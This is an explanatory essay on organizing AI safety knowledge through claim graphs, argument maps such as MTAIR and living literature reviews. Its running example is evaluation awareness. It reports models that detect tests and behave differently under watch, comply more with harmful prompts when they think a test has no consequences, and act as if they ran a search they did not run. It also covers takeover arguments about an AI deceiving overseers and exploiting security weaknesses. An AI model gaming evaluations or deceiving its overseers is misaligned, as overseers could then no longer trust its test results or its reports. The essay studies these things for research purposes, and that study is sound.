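# Confidence-labeled claim graphs for AI safety knowledge

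## What a confidence-labeled claim graph is

A confidence-labeled claim graph is a shared knowledge base that breaks a subject into individual claims, labels each with how confident someone is in it, and records which claims support, depend on or conflict with each other. Most knowledge in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is instead spread across papers, blog posts and company reports, where readers have to work out for themselves which statements depend on which. Four claims about testing AI models illustrate how a graph would organize this material.

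- Claim A: Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, often recognize when they are under test.
- Claim B: Models that recognize a test behave better in it.
- Claim C: Behavioral tests, which put a model in a situation and score what it does, understate how badly models act in use.
- Claim D: Reading model internals, the numerical activity inside the network, will reveal what the tests miss.

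In a claim graph, a claim is a single statement that could be true or false on its own. Ordinary prose tends to combine claims. For example, the entry on this subject in Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, describes models that "increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior accordingly". This combines A with something close to B, so a reader who accepts the first half but doubts the second has no separate claim to mark as doubtful.

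The two halves differ in their evidence, which is strong for A. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, found a starker gap. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of runs from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations.

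Both figures come from asking the model, though, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 26.8 percent of runs on tests for scheming but only 1.2 percent of runs on tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task). So A, though short, covers more than one claim. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, mainly argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

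### Links, tensions and cruxes

A support link runs from one claim to another that the first makes more likely. A and B support C only together. If A is true but B is false, models notice tests but carry on as usual, and if B is true but A is false, models would behave better if they noticed a test but seldom notice one. The graph should therefore have a single link that starts at both A and B and ends at C, because two separate links would imply that each claim supports C on its own.

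A dependence link records that one claim cannot hold unless another does. D depends on C because, if the tests miss nothing, there is nothing left to learn from the internals. The link does not count as support for D, because C could be certain and D still false, for instance if nobody learned to read the internals well enough.

A tension is a recorded, unresolved conflict between two claims or between a claim and a piece of evidence. C is in tension with a result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5. The model voiced awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did, with nontrivial awareness in about 6 percent of the transcripts from its behavioral audit, but Anthropic has so far found "only modest behavioral effects." If models notice more tests and behave much as before, the tests may understate very little. The result does not refute C, because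 the audit did find some effect and covered only the scenarios one developer's auditors thought of. A claim graph keeps both C and the result, and marks the conflict between them until someone finds out which needs revising.

A crux of a disagreement is a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Few people who disagree about C now disagree about A. They disagree about B, on which the experimental evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence for B from an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested, and in some cases it then became more likely to misbehave in honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt it. Against B, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models sometimes comply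 more readily with harmful prompts when they detect a test, if there seem to be no real consequences.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. The researchers sorted the reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B, by the kind of test it described. The model complied with the prompts 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its boundaries. When the researchers inserted one of these interpretations at the start of the reasoning, compliance moved in the direction they had predicted for 10 of 11 insertions, which suggests that the link is causal. A maintainer who accepted this result would split B in two, keep the claim "models that recognize a *safety* test behave better in it", and redraw the support for C from that claim.

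Whether a claim is a crux also depends on the person. The publication Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed so much awareness of testing that its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. This conclusion is weaker than C, because it treats the tests as uninformative, while according to C they are biased toward good behavior. Someone with Apollo's view could give up B as worded without changing their conclusion.

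### The same content as a map, a review and a wiki

An argument map is a diagram of a conclusion with the reasons for and against it, and the reasons for and against those. C would sit at the top, with A and B bracketed together beneath it and the Sonnet 5 result beside them as an objection. D would need its own map, since a map has one conclusion and a claim graph need not have any. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning arguments about AI risk into formal models, lists what mapping should bring out: the claims, the inferences between them, the author's expressions of doubt, and the unstated assumptions. In the example, the wiki's sentence leaves out an assumption that a map would have a box for. The step from A and B to C assumes that models do not also mistake real use for a test. If they did, they would be on their best behavior everywhere. Baek, Li and colleagues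 (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told models outright that they were in deployment, and the models still judged 15 to 55 percent of the interactions to be evaluations. Those prompts were synthetic, and the 5.38 percent that Williams and colleagues measured on real conversations fits the assumption better.

A living review is a literature review that named editors keep updating as studies appear. It would present the same material as a few pages of prose under a heading such as "Does recognizing a test change behavior?", with a table of studies and a dated verdict. In 2026 the editors would have had to update that section for the Sonnet 5 card in June, Zhuang and Aranguri in August, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. For the September card, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's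 internal activity into words. It found runs in which the model recognized a test without saying so and behaved well, and others in which it recognized, also without saying so, a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Prose can explain how both happen in one model, but it is worse at showing which other conclusions should change when the verdict on B changes.

A prediction-linked wiki is a reference whose claims carry forecasts that someone can later score. C can't be scored as written because it doesn't specify a date, a model or a measure. The wiki's editors would have to attach a question to it, such as whether OpenAI's next model will deceive users about its tool use more often in ChatGPT traffic than was estimated before release. Williams and colleagues have shown that a developer can answer such questions. They took past conversations, had an unreleased model write the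 next reply, and counted misbehavior in 20 categories. For GPT-5.4, they froze their predictions before looking at the held-out figures from real use.

Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns, against a forecast of 1.7. The team traces most of the error to differences between its simulation software and the live product, which are unrelated to models recognizing tests. A wiki that used that number to settle C would mark C correct, even though the reasons recorded for it could be wrong.

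### What a label can mean

Suppose an author labels the claims 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.3 for D. The most natural reading of a label is the probability that the claim is true, so 0.9 on B means the author would consider nine to one odds in its favor fair. People also use labels to mean at least three other things, and the same claim can score high in one sense and low in another. The values below are invented.

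| Kind of label | What it answers | Claim B | Claim D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is the claim to be true? | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Evidence quality | How good are the studies that bear on it? | Low: few models, conflicting results | Moderate: careful work on a narrow part of the claim |
| Expert agreement | What share of experts accept it? | 60% | 90% |
| Epistemic status note | How did the author arrive at this view? | "Reasoned from how training works; ran no experiments" | "Read the main papers; a first guess" |

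B is a common case, where the author is confident but the evidence is thin, while D has a low confidence label despite good evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The study has sensible controls and supports D, but it is only one piece of evidence for the general claim that internals will reveal what the tests miss. The internal signal also barely tracked what the models wrote on individual prompts (a correlation below 0.19), which leaves some doubt about what the signal measures. An author can therefore think the study is good and still keep D's confidence at 0.3.

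Expert agreement is easy to mistake for probability. If nine in ten evaluators each give D a 55 percent chance of being true, then 90 percent of them agree with D, but with little confidence. The experts are also not a neutral sample, because the natural people to survey about D work at firms that test models from the outside. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to see inside models because awareness increasingly affects such tests.

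Verbal grades add more ambiguity. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". This could mean a probability near one half, or that the evidence is too poor to support any number. METR's reason was that artificial honeypots are less informative once models can recognize them, which suggests the second meaning.

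### Scoring the labels

Of the four kinds, only a probability can be right or wrong in a way that arithmetic can catch. Say that A and C prove true and B and D false. (C can survive the loss of B, because tests might understate misbehavior for a duller reason, such as covering too few situations.) The Brier score is the average squared gap between each label and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

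((0.9 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² + (0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) ÷ 4 = (0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 4 = 0.2675

Lower scores are better, and the labels did worse than the 0.25 an author would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything. B accounts for three quarters of the penalty, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss far more than a hesitant one.

The score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. About nine in ten claims labeled 0.9 should prove true, but here one of two did, so these labels are badly calibrated. Discrimination is how well the labels separate true claims from false ones, regardless of their exact values. Pairing each true claim with each false one gives four pairs. The true claim has the higher label in two, ties in one and has the lower label in one. Counting the tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.625,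 which means the labels discriminate a little. Li and colleagues used the same measure for how well models spot tests.

The Center for Open Science (COS) divides the Brier score in a similar way in its account of a competition to predict which published research findings would replicate. The score is the uncertainty of the task, which is greatest when half the claims come true, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus resolution, a form of discrimination. For the four claims, this is 0.25 + 0.1425 − 0.125 = 0.2675, as before. Four claims are far too few to judge anyone by, but the same pattern appeared in the competition's last round, which had 41 claims. Findings in the top fifth of the teams' confidence scores replicated 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the bottom fifth, so the scores carried information. But seven of the fifteen teams failed to beat a Brier score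 of 0.25. COS suspects weak calibration was the larger cause, with the most confident predictions coming true much less often than predicted. These results don't determine how to calculate C's number from the numbers on A and B.

### Ancestry

Confidence-labeled claim graphs combine older ideas. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the data behind it, a warrant that justifies the step from the data to the claim, backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably", and the conditions that would rebut the claim. The qualifier is an early form of the confidence label. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel, a theorist of design and planning, proposed issue-based information systems, which let planners record an unresolved dispute as issues, rival positions on each issue, and arguments for and against those positions. Around 2010,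 researchers in the life sciences and computing added nanopublications, which are single machine-readable assertions, each packaged with a record of where it came from.

Whether AI safety should keep its knowledge this way depends on whether doing so improves calibration and research priorities or entrenches early framings. Explicit labels could expose overconfidence, and a visible crux could draw researchers to the most important question. But somebody has to word the claims first. A newcomer who found B already written as a single claim, with a confidence number and links to other claims, might have tried to refine the number without ever asking what kind of test the model thought it was taking.

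## The case for mapping claims and disagreements

People who build claim maps for AI safety argue that the lack of them already harms the field. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a "critical coordination failure" in which billions go into safety research while the technical, policy and strategy communities work within incompatible frameworks.

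Part of the trouble is that different authors make much the same claim in different words. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that matches claims across fourteen sources, dated from 2008 to 2023. A reader who knows one author's argument can use it to find the nearest equivalent in another's. It is about the simplest claim map possible, with no confidence labels and only one kind of link, "closely related". AI Impacts warns that the matches are inexact, and that some entries are steps in an argument while others are items from lists of safety problems. This matters to anyone who wants to build on the spreadsheet, because the name of a problem, unlike a step in an argument, can't be true or false until someone turns it into a claim.

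The builders also think that people often disagree about AI risk without knowing what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of opposing speakers into numbered premises, labels each one as factual, causal or a forecast, and then looks for the points where the speakers diverge. One of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic. His premises include these:

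- Developers train current AI systems on computers connected to the internet, with no air gap (physical separation from other networks).
- Security systems have human and machine weaknesses that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit.
- Such an AI would sooner exploit a weakness than ask people to copy it, because asking is slow and might alert them.

The investor Marc Andreessen could accept the first two and still think Yudkowsky's conclusion absurd. The paper traces their dispute to two root disagreements, over whether the case for existential risk can be tested and whether it contradicts itself. It places their disagreement about whether AI could plausibly destroy humanity under the second. If that is right, the two could argue for hours about the odds of extinction without reaching the source of their disagreement. But the paper's account of the second root is shaky. It infers that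 Yudkowsky sees no contradiction from the fact that he "presents a coherent causal pathway", but Andreessen disputes that the pathway is coherent.

The best evidence that a shared model can settle a dispute comes from outside AI. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, a 2023 article from a project described below, recounts a decades-long disagreement over how to retire the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. The parties included environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies. By the article's account, a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organizations then agreed on one plan, which the state legislature made law. This is one case, reported by advocates of the method, and the parties had a definite decision to make about structures anyone could inspect.

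The same article mentions a less encouraging case, in which superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) discussed AI risk with AI safety specialists. The two groups agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI but still disagreed about the risk. The superforecasters seem to have distrusted long, abstract arguments in general, and a map can't do much with an objection that isn't about any particular claim.

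### Which research rests on which hypothesis

The builders also complain that outsiders can rarely tell from a research program's papers which assumptions the work needs. Two people may both work on making AI safe while assuming quite different things about how AI will develop. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram to show which assumptions different research programs need. They thought that others had already set out the arguments for AI risk at length, but that the field lacked an account of the reasons to favor one argument over another.

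Most of the important boxes in the diagram are hypotheses, phrased as questions. Other boxes hold arguments, failure scenarios, and approaches to preventing them. Arrows marked Yes, No or Defer lead from a question to whatever that answer favors, sometimes with a reason written beside them. Cottier and Shah intended the arrows to show flows of evidence or loose relations, and warned readers who disagreed with a written reason not to follow its arrow blindly. An arrow can therefore mean either support or dependence, which a claim graph would record separately.

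One path begins with the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Cottier and Shah defined AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Someone who answers yes has more reason to answer yes to the later question of whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognize or anticipate. A goal-directed system that meets a safeguard will look for the nearest way around it, and it may have an incentive to deceive its overseers until they can no longer stop it. If failures are that hard to see coming, developers can't count on learning from them. This favors research that aims for something close to proof that a system is aligned, meaning it reliably does what its overseer intends. Cottier and Shah associated this view mainly with the Machine Intelligence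 Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

Someone who answers no to the first question may expect advanced AI to arrive as a collection of specialized services. People would then be more likely to notice failures while they could still fix them, and the diagram leads toward using feedback to correct course. So a dispute about whether to fund proofs or experiments can result from a disagreement about how engineers will build AI.

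Another part of the diagram shows why asking researchers for their opinions one at a time isn't enough. It covers whether contemporary machine learning will scale up to human-level intelligence without fundamental changes. People who doubt that it will have a reason to do foundational research, which seeks a deeper understanding of intelligence, because experiments on today's systems may not carry over. But people who are sure it will may choose the same research if they think alignment needs deep insights anyway, so the scaling question isn't a crux for them. A survey would show that the two groups disagree about scaling, but not that the disagreement makes no difference to what they work on.

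The diagram has no probabilities, and Cottier and Shah said that it covered only the part of the subject that interested them. In a comment, a reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically. The reply was that nobody had written down the reason in detail and, months later, the original thinking was no longer certain. It offered a plausible reason, and explained that another arrow the reader had expected was missing because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow could therefore mean either that two claims were unrelated or that their connection had been left out to save space. Software can avoid this ambiguity by hiding links until a reader asks for them, but somebody still has to record why each link exists.

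### Turning the map into a model

In 2021 a team that included Cottier began publishing a larger version, called MTAIR, in a series of posts. The introduction, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, describes the goals as mapping how the main hypotheses and cruxes relate and turning that map into software that could use probabilities to support planning and decisions. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and a charitable fund's grant later helped the team continue.

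The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing and running decision models. An oval or rounded box stands for a hypothesis or some other uncertain quantity. A box with a bold outline is a module, which opens into a smaller map. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. This is a more exact meaning than arrows had in 2019. Small squares combine inputs with AND, OR or NOT. An AND square would join claims A and B from the earlier example about testing.

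*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team's summary report, describes the modules roughly in order from background assumptions to catastrophe. The early ones cover analogies, such as what human evolution implies about machine intelligence, and the technologies that could lead to "high-level machine intelligence", which the team treats as a likely cause of AI that transforms society. Later modules cover how quickly such systems would improve, whether training would produce mesa-optimizers (learned systems that pursue objectives of their own), and how safety research could change the answers. The last modules cover possible failures, such as a single system or a coalition gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, or people gradually losing control.

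The MTAIR team gave an example of how disagreement on one question can lead to disagreement on others. Whether advanced AI will be an agent affects whether it is likely to try to modify itself or design successors. Whether either is feasible affects how fast its abilities could grow, which in turn affects the chance of catastrophe. Two people with very different estimates of the final risk could work backward through these questions until they found the first one they answered differently. They might disagree about structure, for example if one thinks that AI will be aligned by default and the other that almost no possible AI is. Or they might disagree about quantity, for example if one puts even odds on superintelligence by 2030 and the other is 90 percent sure that it won't arrive before 2050. The team wanted to separate these cases because they call for different remedies. More data may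 narrow a gap between two dates, but it does little to resolve a disagreement between people who don't accept the same model.

#### The second stage

The plan for the second stage was to ask experts for probabilities and their views on the structure, then run a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity from the range the experts consider plausible, uses the model to calculate the outcome, and counts how often each outcome occurs. Readers could substitute their own estimates, and a planner could test how the benefit of a research strategy would change if computer hardware improved faster than expected.

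The team conceded that long-term forecasts about AI were extremely unreliable, but argued that decision-makers rely on them anyway, because anyone who chooses one research strategy over another is implicitly betting on some view of the future. Writing down the probabilities at least lets other people see that view. This is a good argument for making assumptions explicit, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate enough to improve the choice.

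Before asking experts for numbers, the team had to find out whether the experts meant the same thing by the same words. Asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is of little use if respondents define it differently or reject the concept. The team therefore used pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which participants group cards bearing terms from the field and explain their groupings as they go. When the team described the method, it had tried it only on its own members and had not worked out how to summarize the results without long qualitative discussion. The 2022 report presents an initial software version that "can incorporate probability estimates" from experts.

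A working calculation for a much smaller model followed in 2023. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* used the six-proposition argument in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, with estimates that the funder Open Philanthropy had already collected from reviewers. Readers could move sliders to enter their own probabilities, choose which reviewers to trust, and set the weight given to broader considerations, such as analogies with past technologies.

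The results varied widely. The median reviewer's answers implied a 9.15 percent chance of existential catastrophe, but one curve that the model fitted to the spread of opinion implied that half of experts would put the risk below 1 percent and a tenth above 15 percent. The central estimate therefore depends a good deal on how the model selects experts and combines their answers. A few reviewers gave no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question.

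Participants in a workshop on the model also had doubts about the division. One of Carlsmith's steps is that misaligned AI would cause at least a trillion dollars of damage, and they thought this fit several takeover scenarios poorly, including a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. Several wanted to split the proposition that alignment is hard into two, one about the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system and one about the difficulty of building an aligned one. These complaints are arguably a success for the method, since the participants could point to the exact step they wanted to change. They also mean that the reviewers assigned probabilities to propositions that informed readers would have worded differently.

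People also disagreed about what counts as a model. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that two decades of serious discussion of AI risk had not produced one. In the comments on the article, a defender of MTAIR argued that its chain of conditional steps should count. The defender said that explicit models could supply the technical steps, while the political steps would need war games and expert judgment, just as estimating the chance of war over Taiwan would. Another commenter replied that an economist would want a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and AI systems, not a survey of experts' probabilities. On this view, MTAIR organizes opinions about how a catastrophe would happen but does not explain the mechanism.

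MTAIR had planned a full map with expert probabilities, but it thus completed only a broad qualitative map and a quantitative model of one argument. Meyer's system is meant to automate the slowest part of the work by using language models to extract probabilistic models from written arguments.

### From cruxes to priorities

Longterm Wiki, the reference site quoted earlier on evaluation awareness, has a more practical aim. Its creator, Ozzie Gooen, led the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that made forecasting and modeling tools. The Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Ozzie Gooen* describes the wiki as a structured knowledge base of the field's organizations, debates and track records, and as part of his work to improve how the AI safety community prioritizes research.

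The design calls for 30 to 50 cruxes with the dependencies between them, and for a mapping from worldviews to priorities. The mapping would extend the idea behind the 2019 diagram, which shows which research an assumption favors, by showing what someone with a whole set of assumptions should want funded. Take claims C and D from the earlier example, that behavioral tests miss misbehavior and that model internals will reveal it. Someone who rejects C has one less reason to fund research on internals. Someone who accepts C but doubts D might still fund it if the potential benefit were large enough. So besides people's beliefs, the mapping needs their values and the costs of projects, which a list of cruxes doesn't include.

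The design also widens a claim's uncertainty when its page goes unreviewed. To take invented figures, an editor's probability range of 50 to 70 percent might grow to 40 to 80 percent after six months without review. The rule suits a field where a new model can overturn a finding within weeks, and it keeps readers from mistaking an old number for a current one. However, it only makes a stale claim vaguer. Zhuang and Aranguri's result required splitting claim B in two, which no automatic adjustment could have done.

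The wiki's upkeep has been a problem from early on. In February 2026 Longterm Wiki's own review tracker listed many pages as overdue, including several on subjects that change quickly. The page on computing-power monitoring had a three-week schedule and had waited 47 days. A page on the cruxes of AI misuse had a weekly schedule and had waited 14. Most of the tracker's priority scores fit a simple formula, which multiplies the age of a page, measured in review intervals, by a rating out of 100 that appears to be its importance. For the monitoring page, rated 78, this gives:

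(47 ÷ 21) × 0.78 = 1.75

The page on Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was due for an update every week and had gone 51 days without one, but its rating of 23 lowered its score to 1.68. The formula is a sensible way to ration editing time, but a weekly schedule for dozens of pages was ambitious for a project this small, even with AI writing the text.

In June 2026 QURI stopped developing software and doing new research. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen wrote that concern about short AI timelines and limited computing budgets had weighed on the work, and that a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind seemed more valuable. QURI kept no full-time employees. The announcement lists three tools that will keep running and two that will close, and Longterm Wiki is in neither group. It also does not report whether the wiki had changed anyone's research priorities.

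New maps continue to appear. *Arguments Map*, which became its creator's main project in 2026, is meant to chart the arguments about AI risk, with their assumptions and sources, so that readers can work out where they stand and what follows from it. It is meant to cover more than the 2019 diagram, including present harms such as job losses and mass surveillance, and the worry that talk of distant dangers draws attention away from those harms. So far the map exists only in Obsidian, a note-taking program. The project's public page has headings for how the map organizes claims and how outsiders can contribute, but no rules under either.

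### What the builders leave open

The people who built these systems make modest claims for them. Cottier and Shah expected their diagram to reduce confusion and encourage further analysis, but said it was neither comprehensive nor nuanced enough to capture everyone's views. Gooen called Longterm Wiki early and experimental, warned that a percentage without a citation might well be an AI model's guess, and published a list of ways the project could fail.

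MTAIR's team was the most specific. It expected readers to dispute both the values in its model and the connections between them, and proposed adding "meta-uncertainties" to represent doubts about the model as a whole, such as whether it had the right structure or whether anyone can forecast AI decades ahead. A large enough doubt would outweigh whatever the rest of the model calculated. The team also left open whether domain experts should supply the probabilities, since general forecasters might be better at prediction even if experts were better at identifying which questions matter. It thought the conceptual map might prove more valuable than any numbers attached to it, but acknowledged that its interviews with experts might not yield a useful understanding of the field.

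## The case for living literature reviews

The maps in the last section start from claims and attach evidence to them, whereas supporters of living reviews would start from a question. Named editors gather the relevant studies and explain in ordinary prose what those studies show and how far to trust them. They state their confidence alongside the evidence, so a reader who doubts a conclusion can see how the editors reached it and knows whom to contact.

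Living literature reviews come from medicine, where researchers had good methods for combining studies but tended to publish the results late. Their standard tool is the systematic review, which answers a question using a search and rules that another team could repeat. *Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014), which proposed the living version, reported that new studies of neurotrauma (injury to the brain or spinal cord) took a median of 2.5 to 6.5 years to enter a systematic review. Of reviews not updated for two years, 23 percent lacked evidence that would have substantively changed their conclusions. AI safety moves faster, as the earlier example of a living review on test awareness showed.

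### From a fixed question to a version record

The editors of that imaginary review would first fix the question, perhaps as "Do leading models misbehave less in a safety test when they recognize it as one?", and publish a protocol, which is a plan for answering it. They would then set up a recurring search. Cochrane's *living systematic reviews*, guidance from a network that produces many of medicine's reviews, calls for monthly searches. In AI safety, the search would have to cover papers as well as company system cards and blog posts, where much of the evidence appears.

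Inclusion rules determine which of the results the review includes. The editors might accept only experiments that vary a model's awareness of being tested. This would include Zhuang and Aranguri's work, which inserted different interpretations of the test into a model's reasoning, and exclude a study that only counted how often models mention a test. Medical review teams usually have two people apply the rules independently, first to titles and abstracts and then to full papers.

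The protocol also specifies when to update the review. For example, *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, a protocol from July 2026, schedules a search every six months and an earlier update after a major regulatory approval or the publication of a pivotal trial. For the review of AI testing, a system card for a new frontier model could trigger an early update. When an update finds eligible studies, the editors combine them with the old ones, revise the conclusion and rate its certainty again. In medicine, they usually use the four-grade GRADE scale.

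Elliott and colleagues matched the amount of checking to the size of the change. If a search finds nothing, the editors update only the date of the last search. If new studies barely change the result, an editor checks the addition. If they change the conclusion, the new version goes through a fast but full peer review.

The last step is the version record. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa et al., 2024) lists what it should contain. Each version has a number and describes what has changed since the previous one in the question, methods, results and authorship. It also gives the search schedule and any plan for retiring the review. Between versions, a status note tells readers whether work continues. A confidence label needs a similar history so that readers can see which study caused a claim to drop from, say, 0.9 to 0.6.

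Frequent updating raises the risk of false positives, because an editor who tests for an effect after every new study gets more chances to find one by luck. Testing at five evenly spaced points as data accumulate raises a nominal 5 percent false-positive rate to about 14 percent. As remedies, Elliott and colleagues discuss a stricter threshold for repeated tests and a Bayesian analysis, which can start from a skeptical estimate that early results move only gradually. According to Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026), in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, correcting for repeated tests may be important when a result triggers a formal decision, such as a change to a guideline, but is unnecessary when the review only summarizes the best current evidence.

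### How long living reviews stay alive

Most of the evidence on upkeep comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, and it is discouraging. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 living reviews on COVID-19 that Cochrane had published by June 2023. The review teams had never updated 13 of them, had updated eight once, and had updated four at least twice. Six reviews were due for updates at fixed intervals, but only one kept to its schedule. The 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still supposed to be living were missing 119 trials that seemed eligible, about as many as they already covered.

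Wider surveys give different figures, partly because they count different things. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, found at least one update for 34 of 97 COVID-19 reviews, or 35 percent. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Past, present and future of living systematic review*, put the share at 38 percent across health topics, though their collection of 213 publications also included papers about methods. *How often should “living” systematic reviews be updated?* found a much higher share, with 73 percent of 164 reviews reporting updates. Only 30 percent of those reviews specified how often they would update, so readers often couldn't tell whether a review was late.

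*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) measured how late updates were. Of 76 reviews, 19 had both a planned update interval and at least one update. Eight of those 19 had gone more than three times their planned interval since their last version. Longterm Wiki's backlog of overdue pages seems less unusual by comparison.

De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors, who had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews, about why updates stopped. Funding ended, the sense of emergency faded and clinicians went back to their ordinary jobs. Screening search results took a lot of time, and several authors hoped software would take over that work. One team gave up because the new studies kept repeating the old ones without improving on them. Cochrane's editing also slowed. Within three months of submission, it had published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, but none of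 the 13 submitted later.

Across all versions, the median time from search to publication was 152 days. At that pace, a review whose search found the Claude Sonnet 5 system card in June 2026 would have reached readers in November, after another two important results had appeared.

Some authors had a better reason to stop. They didn't expect new trials to change the conclusion, but the Cochrane Library gave them no simple way to tell readers this, and one complained that "nobody knows what we are thinking." Readers can't tell a settled review from an abandoned one. De Silva and colleagues use the word "zombie" for reviews that are living in name only. None of the 76 reviews in the 2023 survey had a retirement notice.

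The workload can also become too much for the team. When Heron and colleagues began their own review of asymptomatic COVID-19 infections in March 2020, their first search returned 89 records. Their February 2021 search returned 4,213. The core team of seven could not keep up, so they recruited twenty volunteers and gradually narrowed the review by excluding small studies of single families and studies of hospital patients. The literature on a popular AI safety question could easily grow in the same way.

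Some teams do keep updating their reviews. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monthly searches and three full updates. Natarajan and colleagues report that the Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, as the evidence grew from 44 studies to 924 randomized trials. Living reviews are therefore workable, but they need people whose job is to keep updating them after the first publication.

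### One author in place of a team

A single author can skip most of this machinery. The economist Matt Clancy writes *New Things Under the Sun*, a living review of social science research on innovation. Each article takes a narrow question, explains the main studies in plain language and says how well they agree. Clancy revises the articles as new work appears. He published lists of updates in the accompanying newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*, in March and May 2025, and the May list dealt with "a big retraction." When a study is discredited, someone has to find every conclusion that relied on it, and a person who wrote all the articles has a good chance of remembering where those conclusions are.

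Clancy expresses confidence in words. An article on whether prediction technologies help novices or experts more has the subtitle "It can go either way." That answer is useful if the article explains what determines who benefits more, which a probability attached to "prediction technologies help novices more" would not convey. The site is also structured partly like a claim graph. Some articles assess the evidence for a single claim, and others link to several of these to build a larger argument.

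The disadvantage is that readers depend on one person's reading and taste, with no protocol or standing search to check them against. They also depend on that person's career. By July 2025 Clancy was hiring for the Abundance and Growth Fund, a grantmaking program at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Longterm Wiki faced a similar risk when Ozzie Gooen took a job elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has paid other specialists to write living literature reviews on Clancy's model, including Florian Jehn's Existential Crunch, which covers research on the collapse of societies. These reviews cover more subjects, but a review with one author still has nobody to take over if that author leaves.

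### The nearest equivalents in AI safety

AI safety has three well-known references that do part of this work, though none follows the full medical procedure. The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a review by accountable editors. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts help write it, and over 30 countries and international organizations back it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because a yearly report could not keep up with the field, the team also published two shorter "Key Updates" in 2025, one in October on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management.

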